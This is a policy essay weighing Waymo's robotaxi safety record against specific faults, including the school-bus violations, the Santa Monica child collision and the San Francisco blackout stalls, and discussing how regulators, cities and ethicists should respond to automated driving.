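Waymo told Education Week that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin figures don't support this, though they are too crude to refute it. The district has a little over 7,000 illegal passes, apparently in a year, so Waymo's 24 are about 0.34 per cent of them. Austin has about a million people, who would drive roughly 10 billion miles a year at the national average. The city accounts for about 8 per cent of Waymo's driverless miles, which suggests that Waymo was driving about 150,000 miles a week there in late 2025, or 8 million a year. That is 0.08 per cent of the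 city's driving, so Waymo's share of the violations was about four times its share of the miles. If half of the human driving was on freeways, where school buses don't stop, leaving out those miles would still put Waymo's share of the violations at about twice its share of the driving.

A better comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped school buses each driver meets. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply this number for each of its cars, but the agency has not published it.

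### Suspension, restricted hours or continued service

The recall raises the question of whether a company may keep its cars running with a fault that it knows about and can repair, because the cars are safer on average than human drivers. Waymo's average supports the argument that a city is better off with the cars than without them, but it does not show that the city is better off with the fault. The choice in November 2025 was how to run the fleet until the fault was fixed.

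The harm from each option can be roughly estimated. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes and 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles. Suppose that humans would drive every mile Waymo gave up, and that a third of its Austin miles fell within the hours the district named. Each week would then look like this:

| Option | Miles given up | Extra injury crashes | Extra serious-injury crashes | Austin bus violations avoided |
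|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole fleet | 2,000,000 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Suspend service in Austin | 150,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Stop in Austin's school hours | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suspending the whole fleet from the decision on 30 October until the update ended on 17 November would have been a poor choice, because it could have led to about 16 extra injury crashes, one of them serious. Suspending all service in Austin makes little sense either, because stopping only during school hours would prevent the same violations with a third of the harm.

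Restricting Waymo's hours would have reduced serious injuries only if more than about one in 150 illegal passes caused a serious injury. That is very unlikely, because at that rate 7,000 illegal passes would seriously injure 47 people, which no school district could overlook. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, because many of its cars were empty, the threshold would be one in 300, still implausibly high. Waymo also says that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. On these figures, the police officer's complaint that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment doesn't show that Waymo was wrong.

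The calculation is much closer if the death of a child would shut the fleet down, as a crash did to Cruise's fleet. Taking Waymo's cars off the road everywhere for a year would lead to about 320 extra injury crashes at its 2025 mileage. For a one-year shutdown, restricted hours would be the better choice if more than about one illegal pass in 3,000 killed somebody. For a five-year shutdown, the threshold would be about one in 15,000. Nobody knows how likely a death is or how long a shutdown would last.

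The table also leaves out options that would have avoided some violations while giving up few miles or none. Waymo could have sent its cars around streets with bus stops during school hours, or told its remote staff to get a second opinion before clearing a car to pass a school bus. Avoiding those violations is worth a slightly slower ride, and Waymo's good average doesn't justify refusing such measures.

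Waymo has accepted limits of this kind for other faults. In 2026 it found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. The company restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while engineers worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA. Waymo had no finished repair in those cases, but in November 2025 it believed it had one for the school-bus fault. That was a fair reason not to restrict driving during school hours at first, but a weaker one after January, because the violations had continued.

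### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving away empty. The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

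Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her much worse injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes many people on the social network X defending Waymo with the same argument.

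Waymo's comparison starts at the moment the girl came into view, with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph. Phil Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down earlier because of the chaos of the school run, or taken another route. He added that young drivers react faster than old ones but have worse safety records. He makes the same objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* to companies that call a crash unavoidable because the car had no time left to stop.

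Arithmetic supports him. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, and 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped any car travelling at less than √253, or about 15.9 mph. The Waymo was within the 25 mph limit, but it was only about 40 feet past a 15 mph zone. If it had still been doing 15 mph when she ran out the same distance ahead, it would probably have stopped before reaching her.

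Nobody has shown that most careful drivers would have been going that slowly. A human driver doing 15 mph but reacting as late as the one in Waymo's model would still have hit her, at 11 or 12 mph. The comparison therefore depends on how much weight to give anticipation relative to reaction, and Waymo's figure covers only reaction.

Waymo's older model, NIEON, mainly estimates when an attentive driver would react. Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, which can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates and avoids danger. Running ReD from the moment the car left the school would be a fairer test.

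The official investigations also cover what happened before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) investigates whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school while children were present. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the agency's questions but not the company's answers.

### The San Francisco blackout and faults across a fleet

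On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff usually respond promptly. At about 5 p.m. they received so many requests at once that they fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

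Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more in situations that the commission's rules class as needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and some stops were unrelated to traffic lights. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that fewer cars send requests.

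Crash statistics can't give much warning of this kind of failure. One driver hesitating at a dark traffic light is a nuisance, but hundreds of cars hesitating for the same reason can block a fire engine and make an emergency worse, even though each car may be behaving cautiously. The same dependence on remote staff contributed to the bus violation three weeks later, when a car stopped correctly but an employee gave it the wrong answer.

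Shared faults also complicate comparisons between a fleet and a human driver. The head of the law firm Witherite told School Bus Fleet that a human who broke the law 20 times around school buses would lose their licence immediately. But in Austin Waymo was driving about as far as 600 ordinary motorists, and 20 violations among 600 motorists would not justify banning all of them. If all 600 had the same bad habit for the same reason, however, the violations would be bound to continue until somebody corrected it. The licence comparison is a good argument for making Waymo correct the fault quickly, but not for giving up all the driving its cars do well.

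### Three legal standards

Under American law, a good fleet average does not excuse a fault. Under the federal vehicle-safety statute, which dates from 1966, a manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must report it and fix it for free, even if its other parts are excellent. The statute defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. In 1975, in a case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a defect can exist if a part fails in a significant number of cases, meaning more than a trivial number.

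Waymo followed this approach in its filing, comparing the risk of passing a stopped bus with the risk of "remaining stationary", although its Safety Board had also looked at how often human drivers pass buses. But the duty to remedy a defect does not require a company to stop driving until the remedy is ready. NHTSA can order a recall or ask a court for an injunction, but in November 2025 its defects office only asked about Waymo's plans. It also warned Waymo that failing to answer its questions fully could cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

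Germany's rules put more weight on the average. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. One allows licensing only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". By that rule, Waymo's record is a strong argument for a licence. Another rule, for unavoidable crashes, says it is "prohibited to offset victims against one another", although programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

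That second rule covers choices between people in an emergency, not whether a fleet should keep running. Another rule, more relevant to the bus case, obliges manufacturers and operators to monitor cars already in use and improve them where this is technically possible and reasonable. So under the German rules, a fleet's good average can justify a licence but doesn't excuse the company from repairing a fault.

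The commission's rules are not binding, but Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, turned some of their ideas into requirements. A car without a driver must be able to obey traffic law by itself, and if it could continue only by breaking that law, it must stop safely instead. If a Waymo in Germany had stopped for a bus and had a similar legal duty to wait, it would therefore have had to stay there.

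Britain combines both approaches. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must also have "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

On the morning of 12 January, the Waymo and five human drivers illegally passed the same school bus. Compared with those drivers, the Waymo did nothing unusual, and it was the only vehicle known to have stopped first. But a careful and competent driver would have remained stopped. A fleet could still pass the British test while doing worse than careful drivers around buses, because the test concerns overall safety. Regulators would then have to decide how many infractions still count as an acceptably low risk.

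In June 2025 the British government planned to allow pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the careful-and-competent standard will not apply to decisions on a fleet's full authorisation until then.

### Koopman and Widen's case against a single measure

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that no single figure for net risk can show that a fleet is acceptably safe. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, they treat a positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall than human drivers cause, as one condition among several. Waymo meets that condition for injuries, but the evidence on deaths is not yet conclusive.

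Another of their concerns is risk transfer, as when early airbags shifted risk onto children. Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, so children probably benefit overall. But nobody has published separate figures for children getting on and off school buses, and the Austin violations suggest that these children may be an exception.

Koopman and Widen also wouldn't let a good record excuse negligent driving. A human driver who runs a red light can't escape blame by proving that she has driven safely for 30 years. Waymo clearly does badly by this standard, because a human who drove past a bus while children were boarding would be negligent. It also does badly on recurring faults, which regulators can require a company to correct even if nobody has been hurt.

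They also expect companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, which require a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The bus fault raises a doubt about Waymo's testing, since a change to the software's predictions reached the fleet before anyone noticed its effect near school buses. An independent assessor could check how Waymo tested that release, though one missed fault doesn't prove that the company broke a standard.

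Their last group of concerns is ethical, and one of them is whether the people who bear a risk share in the benefit. The children in Austin had no say in whether Waymo's cars drove past their buses. Another violation under investigation, two days after the one on 12 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route.

In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Koopman and Widen propose that when a self-driving car causes harm, a court should ask how an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have handled the same situation. If the car did at least as much to reduce the risk as that driver would have, the manufacturer would not be liable for the car's driving. Otherwise it would be liable, even if its fleet had saved hundreds of lives.

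This test is practical because courts already judge human drivers in much the same way. It would also focus the Santa Monica case on whether a reasonable driver would have driven more slowly past the school. Its main weakness is that it applies only after somebody has been harmed. No child was hurt in the bus violations, so nobody would have had a claim for injury. Regulators still have to deal with near misses, and recalls suit that purpose better than lawsuits.

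### When extra requirements delay a safer fleet

A supporter can reply that every added requirement gives regulators another reason to keep out cars that would save lives. A fleet with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of six independent conditions has only a 53 per cent chance of meeting all six. Regulators might then keep a fleet off the road because of a fault that had never injured anyone, even though the fleet would prevent hundreds of injuries.

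Safeguards can also cause harm. Waymo's cars blocked intersections during the blackout because they were waiting for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, the kind of check a cautious regulator might require.

This reply is a strong objection to conditions that a company must meet before launch. If regulators demanded proof that a fleet would never pass a school bus illegally, no fleet could start, and human drivers would go on passing buses illegally thousands of times a year. But most of Koopman and Widen's conditions can apply to cars already on the road. Liability for negligent driving doesn't delay deployment unless companies stay away for fear of lawsuits. A recall need not delay it either. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days while they continued to carry passengers.

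Leaving such faults uncorrected will matter more as the fleet grows. Claims Journal has reported that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times as many as it has now. If every car continued to pass buses as often as Austin's did in the autumn of 2025, the number of violations would rise about fivefold. Finding the cause and writing a correction would cost hardly any more than it does now.

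## The campaign to expand robotaxis and the other ways to save lives

Campaigners for robotaxis want governments to let existing fleets keep running while companies repair faults, and they also want cities that have kept the cars out to let them in. Their best-known appeal appeared in The New York Times in December 2025, when the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to those of a drug trial. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Slotkin wrote that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be "unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". In this comparison, human driving is the placebo and a city that bars robotaxis is withholding a treatment that works.

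Slotkin gave his reasons in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*. After years of treating crash victims, he saw Waymo's figures for 100 million miles, which showed a reduction of more than 90 per cent in the most serious kinds of crash. He concluded that the cars could stop crashes from being a leading cause of death in the United States. Asked about the school buses, he called the fault serious, but said that impatient humans illegally pass buses hundreds of thousands of times a year and can't be corrected with a software update.

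### How doctors stop a trial for benefit

In a large drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison group, and a committee of outside experts checks the results at set intervals. The committee needs strict rules because each extra check makes it more likely that a useless drug will look good by chance. A useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to make a difference if the results are checked once at the usual threshold, and about a 14 per cent chance if they are checked five times. One common method therefore uses a much stricter threshold for early checks. At the first of five, it requires a result that would occur by chance only about five times in a million.

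Waymo's record on serious crashes would easily meet that threshold, but its record on deaths would not meet even the ordinary one. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, the chance of their having three or fewer would be far below one in a billion.

In 1988, despite a similar gap in the evidence, researchers ended the aspirin part of a study of 22,000 American doctors early, because the men taking aspirin were having just over half as many heart attacks as the men taking a placebo. Too few men had died to show whether aspirin saved lives. In the final count, 81 men taking aspirin and 83 taking the placebo had died of heart disease, strokes and related causes. Later trials found that bleeding offsets much of the benefit for healthy people, and in 2022 an official American panel advised people of 60 or over against starting aspirin to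 prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Fewer injuries are stronger evidence of fewer deaths for cars than fewer heart attacks were for aspirin, because many fatal crashes are more violent versions of crashes that injure people.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A stopping rule helps keep researchers from mistaking luck for a real effect, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Medical trials do that by assigning patients at random. Waymo's researchers instead adjust for which streets its cars drive on, and the adjustment would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap between 3 crashes and 58. A ride-hailing company could come closer to a real trial by taking riders who don't mind which kind of car they get, assigning them at random to a robotaxi or a human driver, and counting the crashes. At the rates Waymo reports, 5 million miles in each kind of car would produce about 3 injury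 crashes with the robotaxis and 19 with the human drivers, enough to confirm a large difference. Waymo's fleet drives that far in little more than a week.

Pedestrians also do not consent to robotaxis the way patients consent to a medical trial. Emergency medicine is a closer parallel, because American rules allow some trials on unconscious patients who cannot consent, provided researchers first consult the community where the trial will take place. Cities that want a say over robotaxis are asking for something similar.

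Drug trials and robotaxi expansion are also monitored differently. A trial's monitoring committee sees all the results, often before the drug company does, and can recommend that the trial stop. Waymo itself decides when to expand and holds its own mileage records, while federal regulators receive the crash reports.

A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, whereas Waymo often updates its software, and one update led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Regulators approve a drug for the kinds of patients who took it in the trials. Waymo's published record comes from five cities with little snow, so it is a strong argument for allowing the cars in San Diego but a weaker one for allowing them in Boston in January.

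Even if the analogy to a drug trial were perfect, it would justify less than Slotkin's supporters may assume. When a trial ends early because a drug works, regulators can let doctors prescribe it while continuing to monitor for side effects, but they don't require anyone to take it.

### Counting deaths without a control group

Schneier contrasts Slotkin's argument with the opposite one, from a co-author of *Driving Intelligence*, a book about automated vehicles. The co-author finds it odd that companies still test the cars when a drug trial with "so many deaths" would surely have stopped, and adds that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer drug trial by saying that people would die of cancer anyway.

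Drug companies do make that argument routinely, and the control group tests it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients die on a new cancer drug and 300 of 1,000 die on the old one. A committee that halted the trial because of the 200 deaths would leave later patients with the worse drug. Several of Schneier's readers made this point, and one observed that a committee stops a trial for harm when more people die with the treatment than without it. By that test, three fatal crashes involving Waymos can't be judged without comparing them with the roughly five that human drivers would have been in over the same distance.

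Counting harms without a comparison group is enough only when the harm almost never happens otherwise. Another reader recalled a British trial in which half a dozen healthy young men suffered organ failure soon after an injection. Doctors halted it at once and needed no control group, because healthy young men's organs do not normally fail so suddenly. Road deaths are much too common to be judged without a comparison. The book's author is right, though, that researchers investigate each death in a trial, and committees often stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to stop it for benefit.

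### Massachusetts, New York and Washington

Slotkin's appeal has had little success in several large north-eastern cities. At a hearing in Boston, city councillor Julia Mejia told Waymo's representatives that their cars would let people "choose to not support humans". Massachusetts decides whether the cars may operate without a driver, and in 2026 Governor Maura Healey's office planned to permit them through an economic development bill. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), citing a Boston Globe investigation, reports that the office dropped the provision in the spring after meeting labour leaders, including some from a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers. The state had not revived the provision by 1 December.

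In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, with a fee of $1 million per company. She withdrew the plan in February 2026 after opposition from unions, safety advocates and an Uber-backed drivers' group. Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, reported in September that two legislators had introduced a bill to ban robotaxis and that no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state. Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a human at the wheel had also expired. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the defeat to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. Safety evidence seems to have changed few minds there. Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, reported that researchers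 who had called Waymo less safe than the city's hired cars retracted their report and then found Waymo safer, but that their leader still saw problems.

Washington, D.C., came closer to a compromise. On 10 November 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, presented a revised bill that would have allowed each company up to 200 robotaxis. It would also have given ride-hail drivers the right to organise (Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The committee voted it down two days later (Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, had called it irresponsible to rush when the city faced "a jobs crisis" (Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*).

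Efforts to restrict robotaxis sometimes fail. Minneapolis's city council passed a rule requiring a human monitor in every driverless car, which would have removed most of the reason to run one. The mayor vetoed it, and the council failed to override the veto in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

### The case for expansion

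In The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, Kelsey Piper calculates that cutting American road deaths by 80 per cent would save more than 31,000 lives a year, more than ending all homicides would. She also expects self-driving cars to give people back the time they spend driving, carry people without a licence, and free land that cities now use for parking. A poll by The Argument found that 28 per cent of Americans wanted their town to allow the cars and 41 per cent wanted it to ban them. Piper thinks some of the hostility is really directed at AI in general, and tells readers not to hate "a cure for cancer just because AI invented it".

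De Rugy (2026), in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, begins with a woman in Los Angeles, whose name nobody will ever know, who gets home one evening because the car she encountered was a robotaxi. De Rugy then asks who is delaying the cars, and cites one analyst's count in which labour unions made up 78 per cent of the organisations opposing them and provided nearly 70 per cent of the money, though the analyst admits that the measures are imperfect.

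Piper's estimate of 31,000 lives saved assumes that self-driving cars replace nearly all human driving, which no city council can bring about. The New Republic reports that American companies ran fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in a country with 285 million registered vehicles, and cites a forecast that about 85,000 self-driving cars a year will be sold by 2035. If companies sold that many every year for five years and each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the cars would cover about 0.6 per cent of the miles driven in America. If they were 80 per cent safer than human drivers, they would save about 190 lives a year, which is well worth having but far short of 31,000.

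Slotkin suggested to NHPR that if 30 per cent of cars were self-driving, deaths might fall by 40 per cent. He said he had made up the numbers, but the idea that deaths could fall by more than the share of self-driving cars is sound. If 30 per cent of cars are self-driving, 51 per cent of random pairs of cars include at least one (1 − 0.7²). If a self-driving car avoids 80 per cent of the collisions a human driver would have had in its place, two-car collisions fall by 41 per cent (0.8 × 51) and single-vehicle crashes fall by 24 per cent (0.8 × 30). About half of American road deaths happen in single-vehicle crashes, so total deaths would fall by roughly a third.

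### Jobs and local control

More than 4 million Americans drive for a living. De Rugy expects many of them to find other work in transport, and points out that tellers kept their jobs after cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, because banks opened more branches. The comparison is too hopeful, because a robotaxi does nearly everything a taxi driver does, while a cash machine took over one of a teller's tasks. The number of tellers has also fallen since customers began banking by phone. Piper argues that ride-hail driving pays badly once drivers account for wear on their cars. That is a reason to want better jobs for drivers, but it does little to help those who have no other job.

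Under the Washington bill, a company's 200 cars might drive 10 million miles a year. If all those miles replaced human driving and the cars matched Waymo's record, there would be about 31 fewer injury crashes a year, two of them serious, and perhaps one fewer death in ten years. If each car did the work of two full-time drivers, 400 people would lose their jobs. A tax of 20 cents a mile would raise $2 million a year, or $5,000 for each of them, which could pay for training but would not replace a wage. Keeping the cars out is still an odd way to help these drivers, because more people would be injured in crashes. Second Thoughts argues for supporting displaced workers instead of "supergluing them to their current jobs", and for limiting expansion to companies with a proven record.

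Governments also disagree about who should decide. Texas bars its cities from regulating self-driving cars, while a company that wants to test them in New York City needs approval from both the city and the state (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who tried a version of Lin's dilemma on audiences, asked the Senate not to override state and local rules. He says fire crews and police already subsidise the companies by moving stuck cars and waking sleeping passengers (Smith, 2026, *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*).

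Local control makes sense to the extent that a city's own residents suffer from a bad decision, and most of the people killed or spared on its streets live nearby. But a ban also affects people elsewhere if it keeps companies from gaining experience with snow or old, narrow streets. Local control can also give organised groups too much influence. Drivers who may lose their jobs know who they are and can attend a hearing, whereas de Rugy's woman in Los Angeles cannot. Waymo can also attend, and it is funding a campaign group in New York.

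### Safer roads without robotaxis

Smith told the senators that people are dying today because Americans are careless about road safety in general, "not because we're careful about automated driving." He said that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and that he was ten times as likely to die in a crash in South Carolina as his friends were in Britain. He could cross the street safely in London, he said, even though he couldn't yet hail a robotaxi there. If the United States matched Canada's road death rate, about 18,000 fewer people would die each year.

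Others object to choosing between accepting robotaxi deaths and accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Wilson (2025), in *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, argues that people should plan for a world in which no car kills anyone. Zipper points to Helsinki and Oslo, which have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher charges for drivers and stricter enforcement. Luck plays some part in any one such year, but it cannot explain most of the difference, because a city of Helsinki's size with the American death rate would lose about 75 people a year on its roads, around 15 of them on foot or on bicycles.

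Some of the alternatives have stronger evidence than others:

| Measure | Evidence | Time needed | Political prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | 11 to 44 per cent fewer fatal and serious crashes near cameras, in a 2010 review | Months | Need state permission in many places |
| Roundabouts | About 80 per cent fewer fatal and serious crashes than at the intersections they replace, by a federal estimate | A year or more for each | Mostly local decisions |
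| Speed limiters in new cars | Strong reason to expect a benefit, but less direct evidence | Decades to reach most cars | Need a difficult federal rule |
| More buses and trains | Far fewer deaths per passenger mile than cars | Years | Expensive, but popular in some cities |
| Robotaxis | 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, with little direct evidence on deaths | Decades to reach most driving | Allowed in about a dozen cities, blocked in several others |

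The evidence for speed cameras has some of the same weaknesses as Waymo's. Authorities tend to install cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and crashes would have fallen at some of those places anyway. Anyone who rejects Waymo's figures for lack of a randomised trial should also doubt the evidence for many speed cameras.

Speed control has the advantage of affecting cars people already own. By a common rule of thumb, fatal crashes vary with the fourth power of average speed, so slowing traffic by 5 per cent would cut them by about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴) and save around 6,800 American lives a year. Self-driving cars that were 80 per cent safer than human drivers would have to take over nearly a quarter of all driving to save as many. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told The New Republic that new safety equipment would probably take 25 years to reach the whole fleet.

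The alternatives have some political support. *Senate agrees to limited use of cameras to enforce speed limits* (Drysdale, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 to allow speed cameras in school, safety and construction zones. *Election Recap* (Colon, 2026) recounts how New Yorkers re-elected Hochul and other supporters of public transport in November and defeated opponents of New York City's congestion charge. But the United States has known how to build roundabouts and enforce speed limits for decades and still has a far higher death rate than its peers. Supporters of robotaxis can fairly argue that cheap measures save no lives as long as voters reject them.

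The New Republic also mentions that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, despite the arrival of Waymo's cars. It calls this an increase of 2.6 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.4 per cent. A total of that size commonly changes by 50 or more from year to year by chance, so the figures don't show whether Waymo helped.

### Whether the policies compete

Zipper and The New Republic both accept that governments can pursue robotaxis and other safety measures together. A company pays for its own robotaxis, so keeping them out of Boston would not get the city any more roundabouts. The existence of cheaper measures is therefore a good argument against spending public money on robotaxis, but not against permitting them.

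Speed control and self-driving cars would prevent some of the same deaths, but together they would save more people than either alone. If speed control cut deaths by 20 per cent, and self-driving cars that were 80 per cent safer then took over half of all driving, deaths would fall by 52 per cent in total (1 − 0.8 × 0.6), compared with 20 per cent from speed control alone and 40 per cent from self-driving cars alone.

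Zipper worries that politicians will use the promise of robotaxis as an excuse to put off unpopular measures. This is plausible, but he gives no example, and the Massachusetts Senate backed cameras in the same year that the governor's office gave up on robotaxis. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law article, suggests that robotaxis could instead make stalled policies possible, because a government can more easily impose strict speed enforcement or a charge per mile on a few companies than on millions of car owners. It warns that the opportunity will not last, since such rules become harder to introduce once the cars are popular.

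Supporters who say that delaying robotaxis is deadly should also be asked whether they support speed cameras. If they think it is urgent to save lives with robotaxis but don't care about saving them with cameras, they probably value robotaxis for some other reason.

### If people travel further

RAND's model allows for extra travel, which can cancel the benefit of safer cars. If the risk per mile falls by a fraction *r* and the number of miles grows by a factor *g*, deaths change by a factor of *g* × (1 − *r*). They rise only if:

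*g* > 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

| Fall in risk per mile | Growth in miles that would cancel it |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.11 times |
| 20 per cent | 1.25 times |
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 5 times |

Zipper supposes that self-driving cars are 20 per cent safer and increase driving by 30 per cent, in which case crashes would rise by 4 per cent (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). But Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than that. If every car matched Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, there would be 77 per cent fewer injury crashes even with 30 per cent more driving.

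The objection is stronger for robotaxis than Zipper's example suggests, because the relevant growth is the number of robotaxi miles per mile of human driving replaced. Suppose that half of Waymo's miles are empty, as in California, and that half of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. Only a quarter of its miles would replace private driving, so *g* would be 4, and injury crashes would fall by 28 per cent instead of 82. If the cars were only 70 per cent safer, injury crashes would rise by a fifth. The results are better when robotaxis replace taxis, which also drive empty much of the time.

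The formula also assumes that all the travel replaced by robotaxis was as dangerous as driving. Suppose a mile by bus carries a tenth of the risk of a mile by car. A robotaxi that is 80 per cent safer than a car is still twice as dangerous as the bus. Switching from a car removes eight times as much risk per mile as switching from a bus adds, so the benefit would disappear if eight bus passengers switched for every driver. If the robotaxi drove an empty mile for every mile with a passenger, two bus passengers per driver would be enough to cancel the benefit. The loss could be greater if falling ticket sales led a city to cut its bus services.

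In Zipper's article, Koopman argues for judging road safety by deaths per capita, which would include the effect of extra travel. Discouraging the extra travel would be more sensible than banning the cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* considers a tax on miles and a congestion charge, and Piper wants cities to charge for congestion. A higher charge for miles driven without passengers would deal with the worst of the problem.

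### Whether people should stop driving

The argument that delaying robotaxis leads to more deaths might also justify restricting human driving. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that driving an ordinary car will become wrong once self-driving cars are as easy to obtain, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well and impose less risk on others. They think the state could then ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars, for much the same reasons that can justify compulsory vaccination.

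They rely on the principle that people must not choose a significantly riskier way of doing something when an equally good way is available at similar cost. They think this helps explain why drunk driving is wrong, since a drunk driver could nearly always get home some safer way. They would count even a 5 or 10 per cent increase in risk to others as significant. NHTSA has estimated that a driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. Waymo's figures imply that the average human driver is more than five times as likely to be in an injury crash as one of its cars, which gives some support to the comparison with drunk driving.

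Bhargava and Berkey's conditions are far from being met, because they have in mind cars that can drive anywhere, and no company sells one. Their principle also applies to choices people make now. Someone who buys a large SUV when a smaller car would do, or drives to work when a train is as quick and cheap, exposes other people to extra risk for little benefit. Bhargava and Berkey could accept what their principle implies about both choices, but most drivers would not.

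Piper opposes a ban on human driving and thinks the fear of one explains some of the resistance to Waymo. A ban would presumably save more lives than leaving the choice to drivers, so her position is consistent only if the freedom to drive can sometimes outweigh saving lives. She therefore can't dismiss jobs or local control merely because they also compete with saving lives. She can still argue that permitting robotaxis takes nothing from people who prefer to drive, whereas a ban would take away something many of them value and have already paid for.

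She wants stricter licensing instead of a ban. Courts sometimes let repeat drunk drivers keep their licences because the drivers have no other way to get to work, and officials hesitate to take licences from elderly people who can no longer drive safely. Robotaxis would remove that excuse, but only for people who live where the cars operate and can afford the fare.

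## The same argument applied to AI in general

Some people apply the argument for robotaxis to AI as a whole, as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI can fix. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been blocked "a form of murder". On 1 January 2026 his firm, which invests in technology companies, reissued a podcast episode about the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

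Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI can save lives if people let it.
2. Many common causes of death "can be fixed with AI".
3. So any slowing of AI will cost lives.
4. To let people die by preventing an AI from existing is a form of murder.

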